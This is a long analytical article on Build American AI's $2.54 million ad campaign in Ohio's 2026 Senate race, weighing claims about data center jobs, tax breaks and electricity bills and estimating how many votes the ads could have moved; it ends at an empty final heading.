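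The records show that Build American AI spent at least $2.54 million promoting one side of a leading election issue during the campaign, but they can't establish everything the headline claims about the group's intentions. Showing that the group meant to change the result would require evidence of how it chose its audience, such as instructions to its ad buyers to reach undecided Senate voters or polling it commissioned on Husted's chances.

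## Whether the claims about jobs, taxes and electricity bills hold

The job and investment figures in Build American AI's ad match those in *Economic Impact of Data Centers in Ohio*, a 2025 study from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation. Sherrod Brown's figure for tax breaks comes from the same study. The Chamber represents the state's businesses and lobbies for policies that favor data centers. Three university economists wrote the study. They estimated that data centers supported 95,217 jobs in 2024 and cited more than $40 billion in investment. They put tax incentives from 2017 to 2024 at $2 billion to $3 billion, and Brown used the middle of that range.

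### Jobs and investment

The figure of 95,217 jobs is an estimate, not a count. The economists used an input-output model, which uses a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. They entered data centers' employment and spending, and the model traced the resulting spending to suppliers and then to the stores, landlords and doctors whom all these workers pay, subtracting purchases from outside Ohio at each step. The total includes direct jobs at data centers and their building sites, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs that depend on workers' household spending.

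| Type of job, 2024 | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: permanent operations | 17,320 | 18% |
| Direct: construction and development | 19,537 | 21% |
| Indirect | 30,316 | 32% |
| Induced | 28,044 | 29% |
| Total | 95,217 | 100% |

The multiplier, the ratio of total jobs to direct jobs, is 2.58 here. For every 100 direct jobs (47 permanent and 53 in construction), the model adds 82 at suppliers and 76 from household spending, for a total of 258.

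The study also gives a multiplier of about 5.5 for permanent operations alone, which would mean 550 jobs for every 100 permanent employees. That number appears to be a mistake. Dividing all 95,217 jobs by the 17,320 permanent ones gives 5.5, so the figure includes construction workers and everyone whose job depends on their spending. It can't be used to estimate how many jobs a town would have after construction ends.

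Even the 2.58 figure depends on a generous assumption, which the economists list in an appendix, that enough workers are always available. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the model counts the data center job and doesn't subtract the hospital one. It also counts part-time and temporary jobs the same as full-time ones. The economists mostly wrote that data centers "support" jobs. The ad's word, "created," implies that the jobs wouldn't otherwise exist, which this method can't show.

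The number of permanent jobs is uncertain too. Federal statistics have no separate category for data centers, so the economists used one that covers all data processing and hosting companies. They partly corrected for the difference by raising the share of operating costs spent on electricity from 0.7% to 40%, which lowers the multiplier. But the 17,320 figure still includes people who work in ordinary offices.

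Other researchers have reached very different numbers. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), a study for the Data Center Coalition, has the highest. The lowest come from a study by the Weldon Cooper Center, a research center at the University of Virginia, whose Ohio figures WYSU reported. The Joyce Foundation supported that study, according to the center's *Cooper Center Releases Comprehensive Findings on Data Centers*.

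| Study, with figures for 2024 | Permanent or direct jobs | Construction jobs | Total with indirect and induced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 24,120 | Not listed separately | 106,000 |
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation | 17,320 | 19,537 | 95,217 |
| Weldon Cooper Center | About 4,500 | About 22,300 | Not given in WYSU's report |

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Growing Data Center Industry Employs 15,000 Ohioans* (2025) publicized an earlier study that counted 15,000 direct jobs, while PwC's newer count for 2023 is 24,450. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. PwC found that direct employment in Ohio fell by 1% in 2024, even as the total number of jobs it credited to data centers rose by 19%. The fastest growth was in jobs that depend on construction and equipment spending.

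State records are the closest thing to an official check, though they list promised jobs, not current employees. Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least $2.3 billion in sales tax breaks* reports that Amazon pledged 1,058 jobs in return for its sales tax exemption, and that the other facilities pledged about 30 each on average. The state had 21 exemption agreements in June 2026, so the pledges probably total fewer than 2,000 jobs. JobsOhio, the state's private economic development corporation, testified that Amazon supports about 1,000 direct jobs and 3,000 indirect ones. Amazon accounts for more than half of the $40 billion, so if it has only about 1,000 employees at its data centers, the Weldon Cooper Center's figure of 4,500 for the whole state is more plausible than the Chamber's 17,320.

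The ad also says that data centers have already brought Ohio more than $40 billion in investment. That number has a stronger basis than its source suggests, but it includes planned investment. The Chamber's study describes it as "announced private capital" in one place and as money Ohio has already attracted in another. The study's list of projects includes $23 billion that Amazon committed through 2030 and a $7 billion campus that Cologix had only announced. When the study came out, WYSU described the $40 billion as money that companies "have been and will be" investing through 2030.

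Data center companies had probably spent more than $40 billion in Ohio by the time the ad ran. State tax records show that they avoided $554.9 million in state sales tax in 2024 and $1.57 billion in 2025. At a rate of 5.75%, that implies about $37 billion of purchases in two years, and spending before 2024 and during 2026 would have made up the rest. The study had forecast only $4.36 billion of capital spending for 2025, perhaps because many announced budgets leave out some of the servers.

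Much of that money left Ohio immediately. The economists estimate that servers, electrical gear and other specialized equipment make up more than 60% of a typical data center's cost, and construction 20% to 30%. On $40 billion, construction would be $8 billion to $12 billion.

The investment claim is therefore true, but investment is a poor measure of how much Ohio earned. The campaign accurately quotes a published estimate of 95,000 jobs but exaggerates what it means. Most of those jobs are not at data centers, more than half of the direct jobs are in construction, and nobody has shown how many would have existed without the data centers.

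### Tax breaks

Brown's side repeated the $2.5 billion figure in several forms. On social media, Brown accused Husted of handing out-of-state companies "two-and-a-half billion dollars" in tax breaks to build 226 data centers in Ohio (WVXU, *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat*, 2026). He told Donaldson in an interview that Husted "pushed the legislature to give" the companies that sum (*Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*, 2026).

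Signal Ohio's *Data centers have claimed $2.5 billion in tax breaks since 2017* adds up the state sales tax exemption, state job creation credits and local property tax abatements through 2024. The total is an estimate because the tax department wouldn't release the exemption's actual cost for years in which fewer than ten companies had claimed it.

The department did release actual costs for 2024 and 2025, and they were far higher than lawmakers had expected. CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* reports that the state lost $554.9 million in revenue in 2024 and almost $1.57 billion in 2025, compared with a forecast of $136 million for 2025. Local governments lost another $166.8 million in sales tax in 2024, and Signal Ohio puts the combined state and local loss for 2025 at $2 billion. Sales tax breaks alone came to about $2.7 billion over the two years.

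The cost forecasts were too low because the largest agreements don't cap the tax break. Amazon's 2014 agreement assumed $1.1 billion of investment and a $77 million tax break, according to Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026). Amazon later raised its planned investment to $23 billion, and the tax break grew with it without new approval. State officials had estimated that all the exemptions together would cost $2.3 billion over terms that run as late as 2058. Companies claimed $2.1 billion in state tax exemptions in 2024 and 2025 alone.

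Brown's total was therefore too low by the time he used it, but he gave Husted too much of the responsibility. The $2.5 billion includes two years before Husted became lieutenant governor in 2019. The three companies with 40-year agreements from before then account for $1.8 billion of the $2.3 billion that officials expected to give up. Local governments grant the property tax abatements. Husted's promotion of data centers is still a fair reason to criticize him.

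#### Whether the state gets its money back

The Chamber's economists concluded that Ohio gets back about two dollars for every dollar of tax breaks. They compared about $2.5 billion in incentives with about $5.2 billion in state and local taxes over the same eight years. Google cited this estimate to lawmakers in June.

Less than half of the $5.2 billion came from data centers themselves. In the model, $260 million of the $1.006 billion in taxes for 2024 came from direct activity, $459 million from suppliers and $287 million from household spending. The Weldon Cooper Center's estimates of $128 million in local taxes and $123 million in state taxes, reported by WYSU, are together close to the Chamber's direct figure. Over the eight years, direct taxes were about $1.24 billion, or 50 cents for each dollar of tax breaks. The true amount is somewhat higher because the economists left out a minimum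 annual payment that New Albany collects from data centers.

The two-for-one result also covers only the years through 2024. In 2025, the exemption cost $2 billion, about twice the model's estimate of all taxes for 2024, including those from suppliers and household spending. That is also more than the $1.8 billion the economists expect data centers to generate in 2030. This comparison is a little unfair to the industry because a company gets the exemption when it buys servers, while the taxes from running them arrive over several years. But companies replace servers regularly, and each replacement can be exempt too.

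The cost per permanent job depends mainly on whose job count is right:

| Tax breaks | Per permanent job, if there are 17,320 | Per permanent job, if there are 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion, 2017–2024 | $144,000 | $556,000 |
| $2 billion, 2025 only | $115,000 | $444,000 |

The Chamber's study itself cites an estimate of more than $1 million per direct job but doesn't show the calculation. Even with the larger job count, governments gave up more tax per job in 2025 than the industry's average wage, which the study puts at $76,000. Including construction workers lowers the 2025 figure to about $54,000 per direct job.

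The exemption cost Ohio revenue only from data centers that would have come without it, because the state would never have collected the tax from the others. All of these figures treat the whole exemption as lost revenue. The value of the policy depends on how much of the investment would have come anyway.

By the Chamber's own figures, Ohio collected about $5.2 billion in taxes from 2017 to 2024, including those from suppliers and workers, and gave up about $2.5 billion through tax breaks. Without the breaks, it would have collected about $7.7 billion if every project had still come. Losing 32% of the investment would have reduced that to the $5.2 billion Ohio actually collected. The tax breaks therefore paid for themselves only if they attracted at least about a third of the investment, or two-thirds if only direct taxes count. At 2025's cost, they would have to attract about two-thirds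 even with suppliers' and workers' taxes included, unless tax receipts rose a lot that year.

The study estimates that ending the exemption would reduce investment by 35%, just above the break-even point for the earlier period, but its stated assumptions don't lead to that number. The economists assume that ending the exemption would raise building costs by 6% to 8%, and that investment responds with an elasticity of −0.45. By the usual definition, this means a 1% rise in cost reduces investment by 0.45%, so a 7% rise would reduce it by about 3%. The study treats each project as either going ahead in full or leaving the state, which could make the losses larger, but it doesn't show how this raises the figure from 3% to 35%. If the true figure is closer to 3%, Ohio would collect far more tax without the exemption.

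Elsewhere the same economists write that tax breaks alone "rarely sway location decisions" and that power, fiber, land and skilled workers matter more. They still recommend keeping the exemption, because neighboring states offer similar ones. Dan Diorio, vice president of the Data Center Coalition, likewise says in Signal Ohio's *He's trying to win this election* that at least 36 other states have such an exemption and that suspending Ohio's would put it at a disadvantage. The claim that tax breaks rarely sway decisions and the warning about suspending Ohio's could both be correct, because a tax break can have little influence when every state offers it and much more if only one withdraws it. OpenAI announced its Pike County campus while new exemptions were on hold, which suggests that at least one very large project did not depend on already having an agreement.

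Ten of the 14 Ohio economists surveyed by the research group Scioto Analysis agreed that the incentives are an inefficient way to stimulate job growth, the Times Leader reported. Policy Matters Ohio, which opposes the exemption, calculated with the research group Good Jobs First that traditional public schools could have received $374 million of the revenue lost in 2025, or $262 per student. That calculation assumes companies would have bought the same equipment in Ohio without the exemption. This assumption favors the critics as much as the 35% figure favors the Chamber.

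The evidence supports Brown's claim about the size of the tax breaks, but not his claim that Husted gave them. The industry's claim that the breaks pay for themselves is unproven for the years through 2024 and looks doubtful for 2025.

### Electricity bills

Data centers affect household bills partly through a market that few customers have heard of. PJM Interconnection operates the grid for Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states. Besides arranging the daily supply of electricity, it pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. The price it pays is the capacity price, and an auction sets it. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* describes the basic procedure:

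1. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a year that starts in June and adds a reserve for emergencies.
2. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. Companies can also offer to reduce their customers' use when supplies are short.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offer first, then the next cheapest, until it has enough.
4. Every seller receives the price of the last offer PJM accepted, including those who asked for much less.

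Utilities and other electricity suppliers then pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to customers.

Because of the fourth step, a small increase in demand can cost everyone a lot. Suppose a region needs 80 megawatts, and plants offer 50 megawatts at $50 per megawatt per day, 30 at $100 and 20 at $300. The price is $100, and customers pay $8,000 a day. Then a data center opens that needs 10 megawatts. PJM has to accept part of the $300 offer, so the price for all 90 megawatts becomes $300, and the daily cost rises to $27,000. The data center pays $3,000 of that, and the other customers' cost rises from $8,000 to $24,000, although they use no more power.

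PJM's actual prices rose in much the same way. The table shows what each price would mean for a household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak demand, a round number chosen for illustration. Prices for the first two years come from a July release by PJM (2025), the 2027–28 price from a December release by PJM (2025), and the last result from PJM (2026) and Utility Dive.

| Year, June to May | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for a household using 3 kilowatts at peak |
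|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The price for the year before was about a tenth of the 2025–26 price, so the same household would have paid roughly $30. The last three prices in the table look stable only because each reached a legal maximum. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained about high prices, federal regulators approved a cap of about $325 for two auctions, according to S&P Global (2025). They later allowed a cap for the 2028–29 auction too. Without it, that auction's price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At that price, the example household would have paid $607 a year.

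High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, but the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources. The auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, a bigger gap than in the previous auction.

#### How much of the increase is due to data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks the auctions for fairness, has recalculated them without data centers' demand. Innovation Ohio's *Toolkit*, a guide for critics of the industry, attributes nearly two-thirds of the one-year jump to data centers. The guide says that "electricity costs" rose tenfold, but that increase was in the capacity price. The two-thirds estimate covers all of PJM, including Virginia, which has far more data centers than Ohio. Blocking a project in Ohio would therefore remove only part of the pressure on Ohio bills.

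The example household's yearly capacity cost rose by about $330 between 2024–25 and 2026–27. If data centers account for the same two-thirds share of that increase, they added roughly $220 a year, or about $18 a month. From June 2025 through October 2026, just before the election, the extra cost due to data centers would total about $270.

Other evidence also points to a noticeable but limited effect. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the state's advocate for residential customers, reports that supply prices rose 10% to 35% in June 2025, when the first of the high capacity prices took effect. The Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told PolitiFact that supply makes up 30% to 50% of a household's bill. Together these figures imply that total bills rose 3% to 18%. PJM expected the next year's capacity price to add another 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills.

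Brown claimed much larger increases. In the ads that MPR News quoted, the claimed increase was thousands of dollars, and Brown told Signal Ohio that Husted had forced Ohioans to pay "thousands more."

The typical household's yearly bill did not rise by that much. Abernethy (2026), in *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike*, used state data to calculate an average yearly bill of about $1,070 in October 2019. By June 2026 the monthly average was $155.65, or $1,868 a year, so even the entire bill was less than $2,000. The increase was about $800, though the article also gives it as $702.

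The claim could instead refer to the total extra amount a household has paid over several years. If bills rose steadily from 2019 to June 2026, that amount would be between $2,300 and $2,700. That would be "thousands," but it would include every cause of higher prices. The experts Abernethy interviewed also blamed wars in Ukraine and Iran, expensive natural gas and the way Ohio utilities buy power. General inflation would also have raised bills since 2019.

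The $270 estimate leaves out some costs. Data centers can raise the price of electricity itself as well as the price of capacity, and Ohio utilities have cited them in requests to charge more for local and long-distance lines. Molly Bryden of Policy Matters Ohio told Abernethy that some approved requests may add $10 a month in the coming years. For data centers to have cost a typical household $2,000 by the election, these other costs would have to be more than six times the capacity effect. Innovation Ohio cites a forecast by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that data centers will add $70 a month to an average Ohio family's bill by 2028. If that forecast is right, the added cost could eventually total thousands of dollars, but only after more than two years at that level.

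#### Whether data centers pay their own way

Moore reported that the industry's ads claim "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs." The Connected Ohio campaign that Baumhardt described only promises that data centers will pay them.

Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists disputes the claim because most arrangements leave out the cost of new power plants. He also told Moore that some agreements over transmission lines "push costs to all consumers." AEP Ohio's tariff partly addresses this objection by making data centers in its territory pay for capacity they reserve but don't use. However, no Ohio rule makes a data center compensate other customers for a higher auction price. In the example above, the neighbors' costs tripled even though the new data center paid for every megawatt it used.

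In 2024, state analysts in Virginia found that the state's electricity rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*. But they warned that growing demand would probably raise costs for everyone, because utilities would have to build more infrastructure and might need to import expensive power.

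Some research suggests that large customers can lower rates. A utility's lines and substations cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. If they cost $100 million a year and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of that cost. A large new customer that adds 250 million kilowatt-hours brings that down to 8 cents, as long as it doesn't need much new equipment. Fortune (2026) describes a study that associated data centers with about 6% lower state-level electricity prices. Its co-author Asa Watten works at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help fund. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growing demand was associated with lower retail prices, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*.

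Both findings come from past data, and both articles warn that the pattern may not last. The findings conflict with the auction results less than they seem to, because the effect of a new customer depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. When a grid has spare power plants and lines, a new customer shares the existing costs. PJM no longer has spare capacity, so each new data center there increases competition for a limited supply. A national average over earlier years is therefore poor evidence about Ohio bills after June 2025.

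Brown was right that data centers have raised Ohioans' bills, but "thousands" was a large exaggeration. The best available evidence puts the increase by the election in the hundreds of dollars per household. The industry's claim is true of the electricity that data centers buy, but misleading about the higher prices their demand causes for everyone else.

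## The election result and what the ads could have changed

Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by 5.3 points on November 3, with 2,354,302 votes to Husted's 2,104,029. A Libertarian and an independent shared nearly all of the remaining 5%. About 4.7 million Ohioans voted, a record number and 59.2% of those registered, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026).

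The race looked much closer on election night. CNN projected a Brown victory at 11:01 p.m., when he led 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown makes comeback with Senate win*, give almost the same figures from the Associated Press. For Brown's lead to grow from about 2 points to 5.3, the remaining ballots must have favored him by roughly 30 points. The most likely reason is that large, heavily Democratic cities often finish counting late.

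Ohio certified its statewide results on December 4. Counties were still auditing their ballots, and the state can amend the certification if they find errors. A recount in Lucas County had already added more than 2,500 missing votes and changed the winner of a state House race. An error of that size would not change the winner of the Senate race, which was decided by 250,273 votes.

Democrats won every statewide executive office except auditor. The last four rows of this table come from nearly complete counts.

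| Office | Democrat | Republican | Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Amy Acton, 52.6% | Vivek Ramaswamy, 44.1% | 8.5 points |
| US Senate | Sherrod Brown, 50.2% | Jon Husted, 44.9% | 5.3 |
| Secretary of state | Allison Russo, 50.3% | Robert Sprague, 46.8% | 3.5 |
| Treasurer | Seth Walsh, 50.6% | Jay Edwards, 49.5% | 1.1 |
| Attorney general | John Kulewicz, 50.3% | Keith Faber, 49.7% | 0.6 |
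| Auditor | Annette Blackwell, 49.2% | Frank LaRose, 50.8% | −1.6 |

### Local votes on data centers

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. They took the restrictive side in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. The industry therefore lost all 21 votes in Ohio.

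Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, describes what the 18 Ohio communities were deciding:

| Question | Where | Early or unofficial result, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or heavily restrict data centers | 13 communities, including Trenton, Sunbury, Piqua and Defiance | 80% in favor in Trenton |
| Keep the rezoning of four sites for a data center project | Wilmington, in four referendums | About 80% against |
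| Limit large data centers to preserve farmland | Monroe and Sprigg townships | – |
| Block a campus already under construction | Ashville | In favor |
| Set conditions for local tax breaks | Perry | More than 87% in favor |

News outlets classify these measures differently. The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) counts ten bans. Several of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts, the same limit that Conserve Ohio wants to put in the state constitution. The Perry measure requires developers who want tax breaks to limit noise and give the village financial guarantees, but it doesn't ban anything. It won more support than the Trenton ban did.

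Some of the votes may stop less construction than their supporters hope. Trenton's organizers want to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but the ban probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby. In Sunbury, it was still unclear after the vote whether a possible Amazon project that had worried residents would go ahead.

The results are strong evidence about these 18 communities but weaker evidence about Ohio as a whole, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organized, often because a developer has proposed a specific project. But polls had found large statewide majorities against building data centers nearby, so the direction of the votes was not surprising.

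The other two states where Build American AI advertised were Wisconsin and Kansas. Wisconsin had one local measure, which requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Democrats won in Kansas, which *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) includes among the states that people had long considered unwinnable for the party.

### Whether data centers decided the Senate race

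In *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, Miller (2026) calls data centers a clear loser. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Zuckerman and Tobias write that affordability and data centers "played heavily" in Brown's campaign.

The NBC figure shows that people cared about data centers, but not that the issue changed their votes. A lifelong Democrat who hated data centers could call them a major factor, and so could a construction worker who voted for Husted to protect his job. Exit polls also let voters name many factors, and most people who call an issue important would have voted for the same party without it.

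David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, gave a different explanation before the election. "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted," he told Stevenson. CNN's exit poll of Ohio voters fits that account. In the poll, 57% disapproved of Trump's performance, and 85% of that group voted for Brown, supplying nearly all of his votes. Most of these voters were probably Democrats already, though, so Trump drove away fewer people than the poll suggests.

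The exit poll also suggests that fewer Trump supporters turned out. Among people who voted in 2026, 49% said they had voted for Trump in 2024 and 43% for Kamala Harris, a gap of 6 points, compared with Trump's actual margin of 11.2 points in Ohio. People sometimes misreport past votes, but if these answers are roughly right, Trump's 2024 advantage had shrunk by about half even without counting voters who switched parties. Brown also won 10% of Trump's voters, while Husted won 1% of Harris's.

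In the governor's race, Ramaswamy did worse than Husted, losing by 8.5 points, even though he had promised to halt new data centers until the legislature acted. That policy was stricter than Acton's and far stricter than anything Husted proposed. If data centers had been the reason Husted lost, Ramaswamy should have done better than Husted. The comparison is imperfect because Ramaswamy had praised the boom a year earlier and had other weaknesses, but it shows that adopting a popular position on data centers was not enough to get a Republican elected in Ohio in 2026.

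The less prominent races give a rough idea of how much of Brown's margin came from party alone. Across the four lower offices in the table, including the auditor's race, which they lost, Democrats had an average margin of 0.9 points. Brown's margin was 4.4 points higher. That difference combines the effects of everything specific to the Senate race, including his long career, his $68 million in donations, Husted's record and data centers. In 2024, when data centers were not a major issue, Brown lost by 3.6 points while Harris lost Ohio by 11.2, so he had already run well ahead of his party.

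The votes on local measures also imply that many people voted against data centers and for Husted on the same ballot. About 80% of voters in both Trenton and Wilmington opposed data centers. Brown reached 80% of the vote in only one congressional district, around Cleveland, and did far worse in southwestern Ohio, where Trenton and Wilmington are.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Ohio results support that judgment but don't rule out a smaller effect, perhaps a point or two, which neither the exit polls nor a comparison of races could isolate. Brown had tied data centers to electricity bills, so a voter angry about the cost of living might have blamed Trump, Husted and data centers at once.

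### What experiments show about political ads

Researchers have measured the effect of political ads by showing them to randomly chosen people, by varying where and when real campaigns advertise, and by comparing neighboring places that received different amounts of advertising.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In them, 34,000 people watched either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then answered questions about the candidates. The 49 campaign ads moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

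In a survey, everyone watches the ad and answers questions right afterward, whereas viewers at home may ignore an ad or see it 20 times. Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly assign when television advertising started and how much ran in different parts of the state (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The experiment covered about $2 million of television and radio ads, close to what Build American AI spent in Ohio, and the researchers interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. The ads had a strong effect on support for Perry, but most of it faded within about a week.

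The last ad DeSmog found in Ohio ran 13 days before the election. If the ads' effect faded as fast as Perry's, little would have remained by November 3. The campaign could still have influenced people who voted early, while the ads were on the air.

Other researchers have compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where voters can be similar but receive different stations and so different ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) did this in *Political Advertising and Election Results* for the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. When one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point.

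*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) applied a similar method to elections from 2000 to 2018 and also followed the same places over time. Ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Sides and colleagues found that ads mostly changed people's minds, while Spenkuch and Toniatti found that ads mostly changed which party's supporters voted.

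The strongest evidence against campaign persuasion comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018), which combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and estimated an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or home visits, so they are weaker evidence about television. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who might care. Husted's support for data centers was such a position, so this exception applies more to Brown's ads than to Build American AI's.

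*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 617 ads that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Some ads worked clearly better than others, but common theories about persuasion did a poor job of predicting which. A group could therefore get more from the same budget by testing several scripts first. Nobody has reported whether Build American AI tested its scripts this way.

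Nearly all of this research concerns ads about candidates. People may be easier to persuade about a policy, where they have no party label to guide them. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, studied a political group that mailed voting advice to randomly chosen Oregon precincts in 2008. The mailings changed how people voted on the state's ballot measures, and the results suggested that two measures would have passed without the mailings. Build American AI's ads might likewise have improved some viewers' opinion of data centers, but getting those viewers to vote for Husted as a result is much harder.

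### How many votes $2.54 million could have moved

To defeat Brown, the ads would have had to persuade another 125,137 of his voters, or about one in 19, to choose Husted. That is half of Brown's margin, because each switch takes a vote from Brown and gives it to Husted.

The Build American AI ads cost $2.54 million, or about $20 for each vote they would have had to switch. Outside groups spent more than $200 million supporting Husted. At that rate, their ads would have switched nearly 10 million votes, twice the number of people who voted. The comparison is imperfect because rival campaigns cancel out much of each other's advertising, and the first ads on a subject may persuade more people than later ones. But it shows how unusually effective the Build American AI ads would have had to be.

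A more generous estimate, based on the survey experiments, assumes that the ads worked as well as an ad for a candidate, that every voter saw them, and that the effect lasted until election day. Applying the 0.7-point average from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck to all 4.69 million voters would give Husted about 33,000 more votes. Even if all of them came from Brown, they would be only about a quarter of what he needed.

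A more realistic estimate has to account for the steps between seeing an ad about data centers and changing a Senate vote. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who saw the ads several times | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Of those, share whose view of data centers improved | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Of those, share who still held that view when they voted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
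| Of those, share who switched from Brown to Husted because of it | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Votes switched | About 70 | About 1,200 | About 9,800 |
| Reduction in Brown's margin | Under 0.01 points | 0.05 points | 0.4 points |

In the middle column, 50% of 4.69 million voters is about 2.3 million people. Of these, 2% is about 47,000, and half of them still felt the same way when they voted. One in 20 of that half switched their vote, which gives about 1,200 votes. Every assumption in the high column favors the ads, but the result is still less than a tenth of the votes Husted needed.

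The ads could also have lost Husted votes. Some viewers were angry about data centers, and the ads could have made the issue more prominent to them without changing their opinion of it.

The ads probably affected opinion of data centers more than they affected the Senate race. In the middle column, they give about 47,000 voters a better view of data centers, although many later lose it. The 47,000 are 1% of the electorate, too few for an ordinary poll to detect.

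### Why Brown's lead does not settle the question

Brown led by 8 points in Fox News' August poll, before the ads began. His lead was 2 points on election night and grew to 5.3 as officials finished counting. Sampling error in the August poll could explain the difference between 8 points and 5.3, so the smaller margin does not show that the ads, or anything else, cost him support.

Other polls don't show a steady decline either. Bowling Green State University's poll had Brown ahead by 3 points in early September and by 6 a month later, after the ads had been running for weeks. Marist had Brown ahead by 8 among registered voters in late September and by 9 in mid-October.

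Even a real decline wouldn't show that the ads caused it. According to Stevenson, the *Columbus Dispatch* put total advertising in the race at more than $500 million, so Build American AI's ads were about 0.5% of the total. Trump held a rally for Husted on October 12, and undecided Republicans may have returned to their party as the election approached. Democrats were also spending about 11 times as much as Build American AI on data center ads in Ohio.

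Brown's victory doesn't show that the ads failed either, since he might have won by 5.4 points or by 5.7 without them. The group was also preparing for the 2027 legislative sessions, so it might consider the money well spent whoever won the Senate seat.

One pair of polls does show an improvement for the industry. Support for a temporary ban on data centers fell from 78% of likely voters in Bowling Green's early September survey to 71% in its next survey, which ended on October 9. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so a 7-point drop is somewhat larger than chance alone would usually produce. But the questions may have been worded differently, and Ohioans heard many other messages in the same month. Even after the drop, a large majority still favored a ban.

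### A study that could measure the effect

The missing evidence is what would have happened in Ohio without the ads. Market borders offer one way to estimate it. Most viewers in Van Wert County, on the Indiana border, watch stations from Fort Wayne, while neighboring Allen County has its own stations in Lima. If Build American AI bought time in Lima but none in Fort Wayne, residents of the two counties had the same candidates on their ballots but different exposure to the ads. A full study would use every such pair in the state:

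1. Researchers would add up the group's ads in each market from the stations' public files, using final invoices instead of orders.
2. They would pair neighboring Ohio counties, or preferably precincts, on opposite sides of a market border.
3. For each pair, they would compare how much Brown's share of the vote changed between 2024 and 2026. Having the same Democratic candidate in both elections removes one common source of error.
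4. They would adjust for all the other Senate ads in each market, and then check whether Husted did better where Build American AI had advertised more.

Adjusting for other ads would be the hardest part, because every campaign buys television time by market, and a market where Build American AI spent heavily probably also received more ads from Brown and from Husted's supporters. If the ads moved the margin by only 0.05 points, as in the middle estimate, ordinary differences between counties would hide the effect. A study of this kind could rule out a large effect but probably couldn't distinguish a small one from zero.

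An experiment would show more clearly whether the ads changed opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch either the actual ad or an unrelated one, then ask them about data centers and the Senate race that day and again two weeks later. They would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point change on a question that divides people evenly. For a 1-point change, they would need roughly 40,000 in each group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample required.

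For its next campaign, Build American AI could copy the Perry experiment by randomly choosing which markets to advertise in first and polling all of them. That would measure how the ads affect actual viewers. A 2027 campaign about state legislation would suit this method because there would be fewer competing election ads.

### The industry's money after the election

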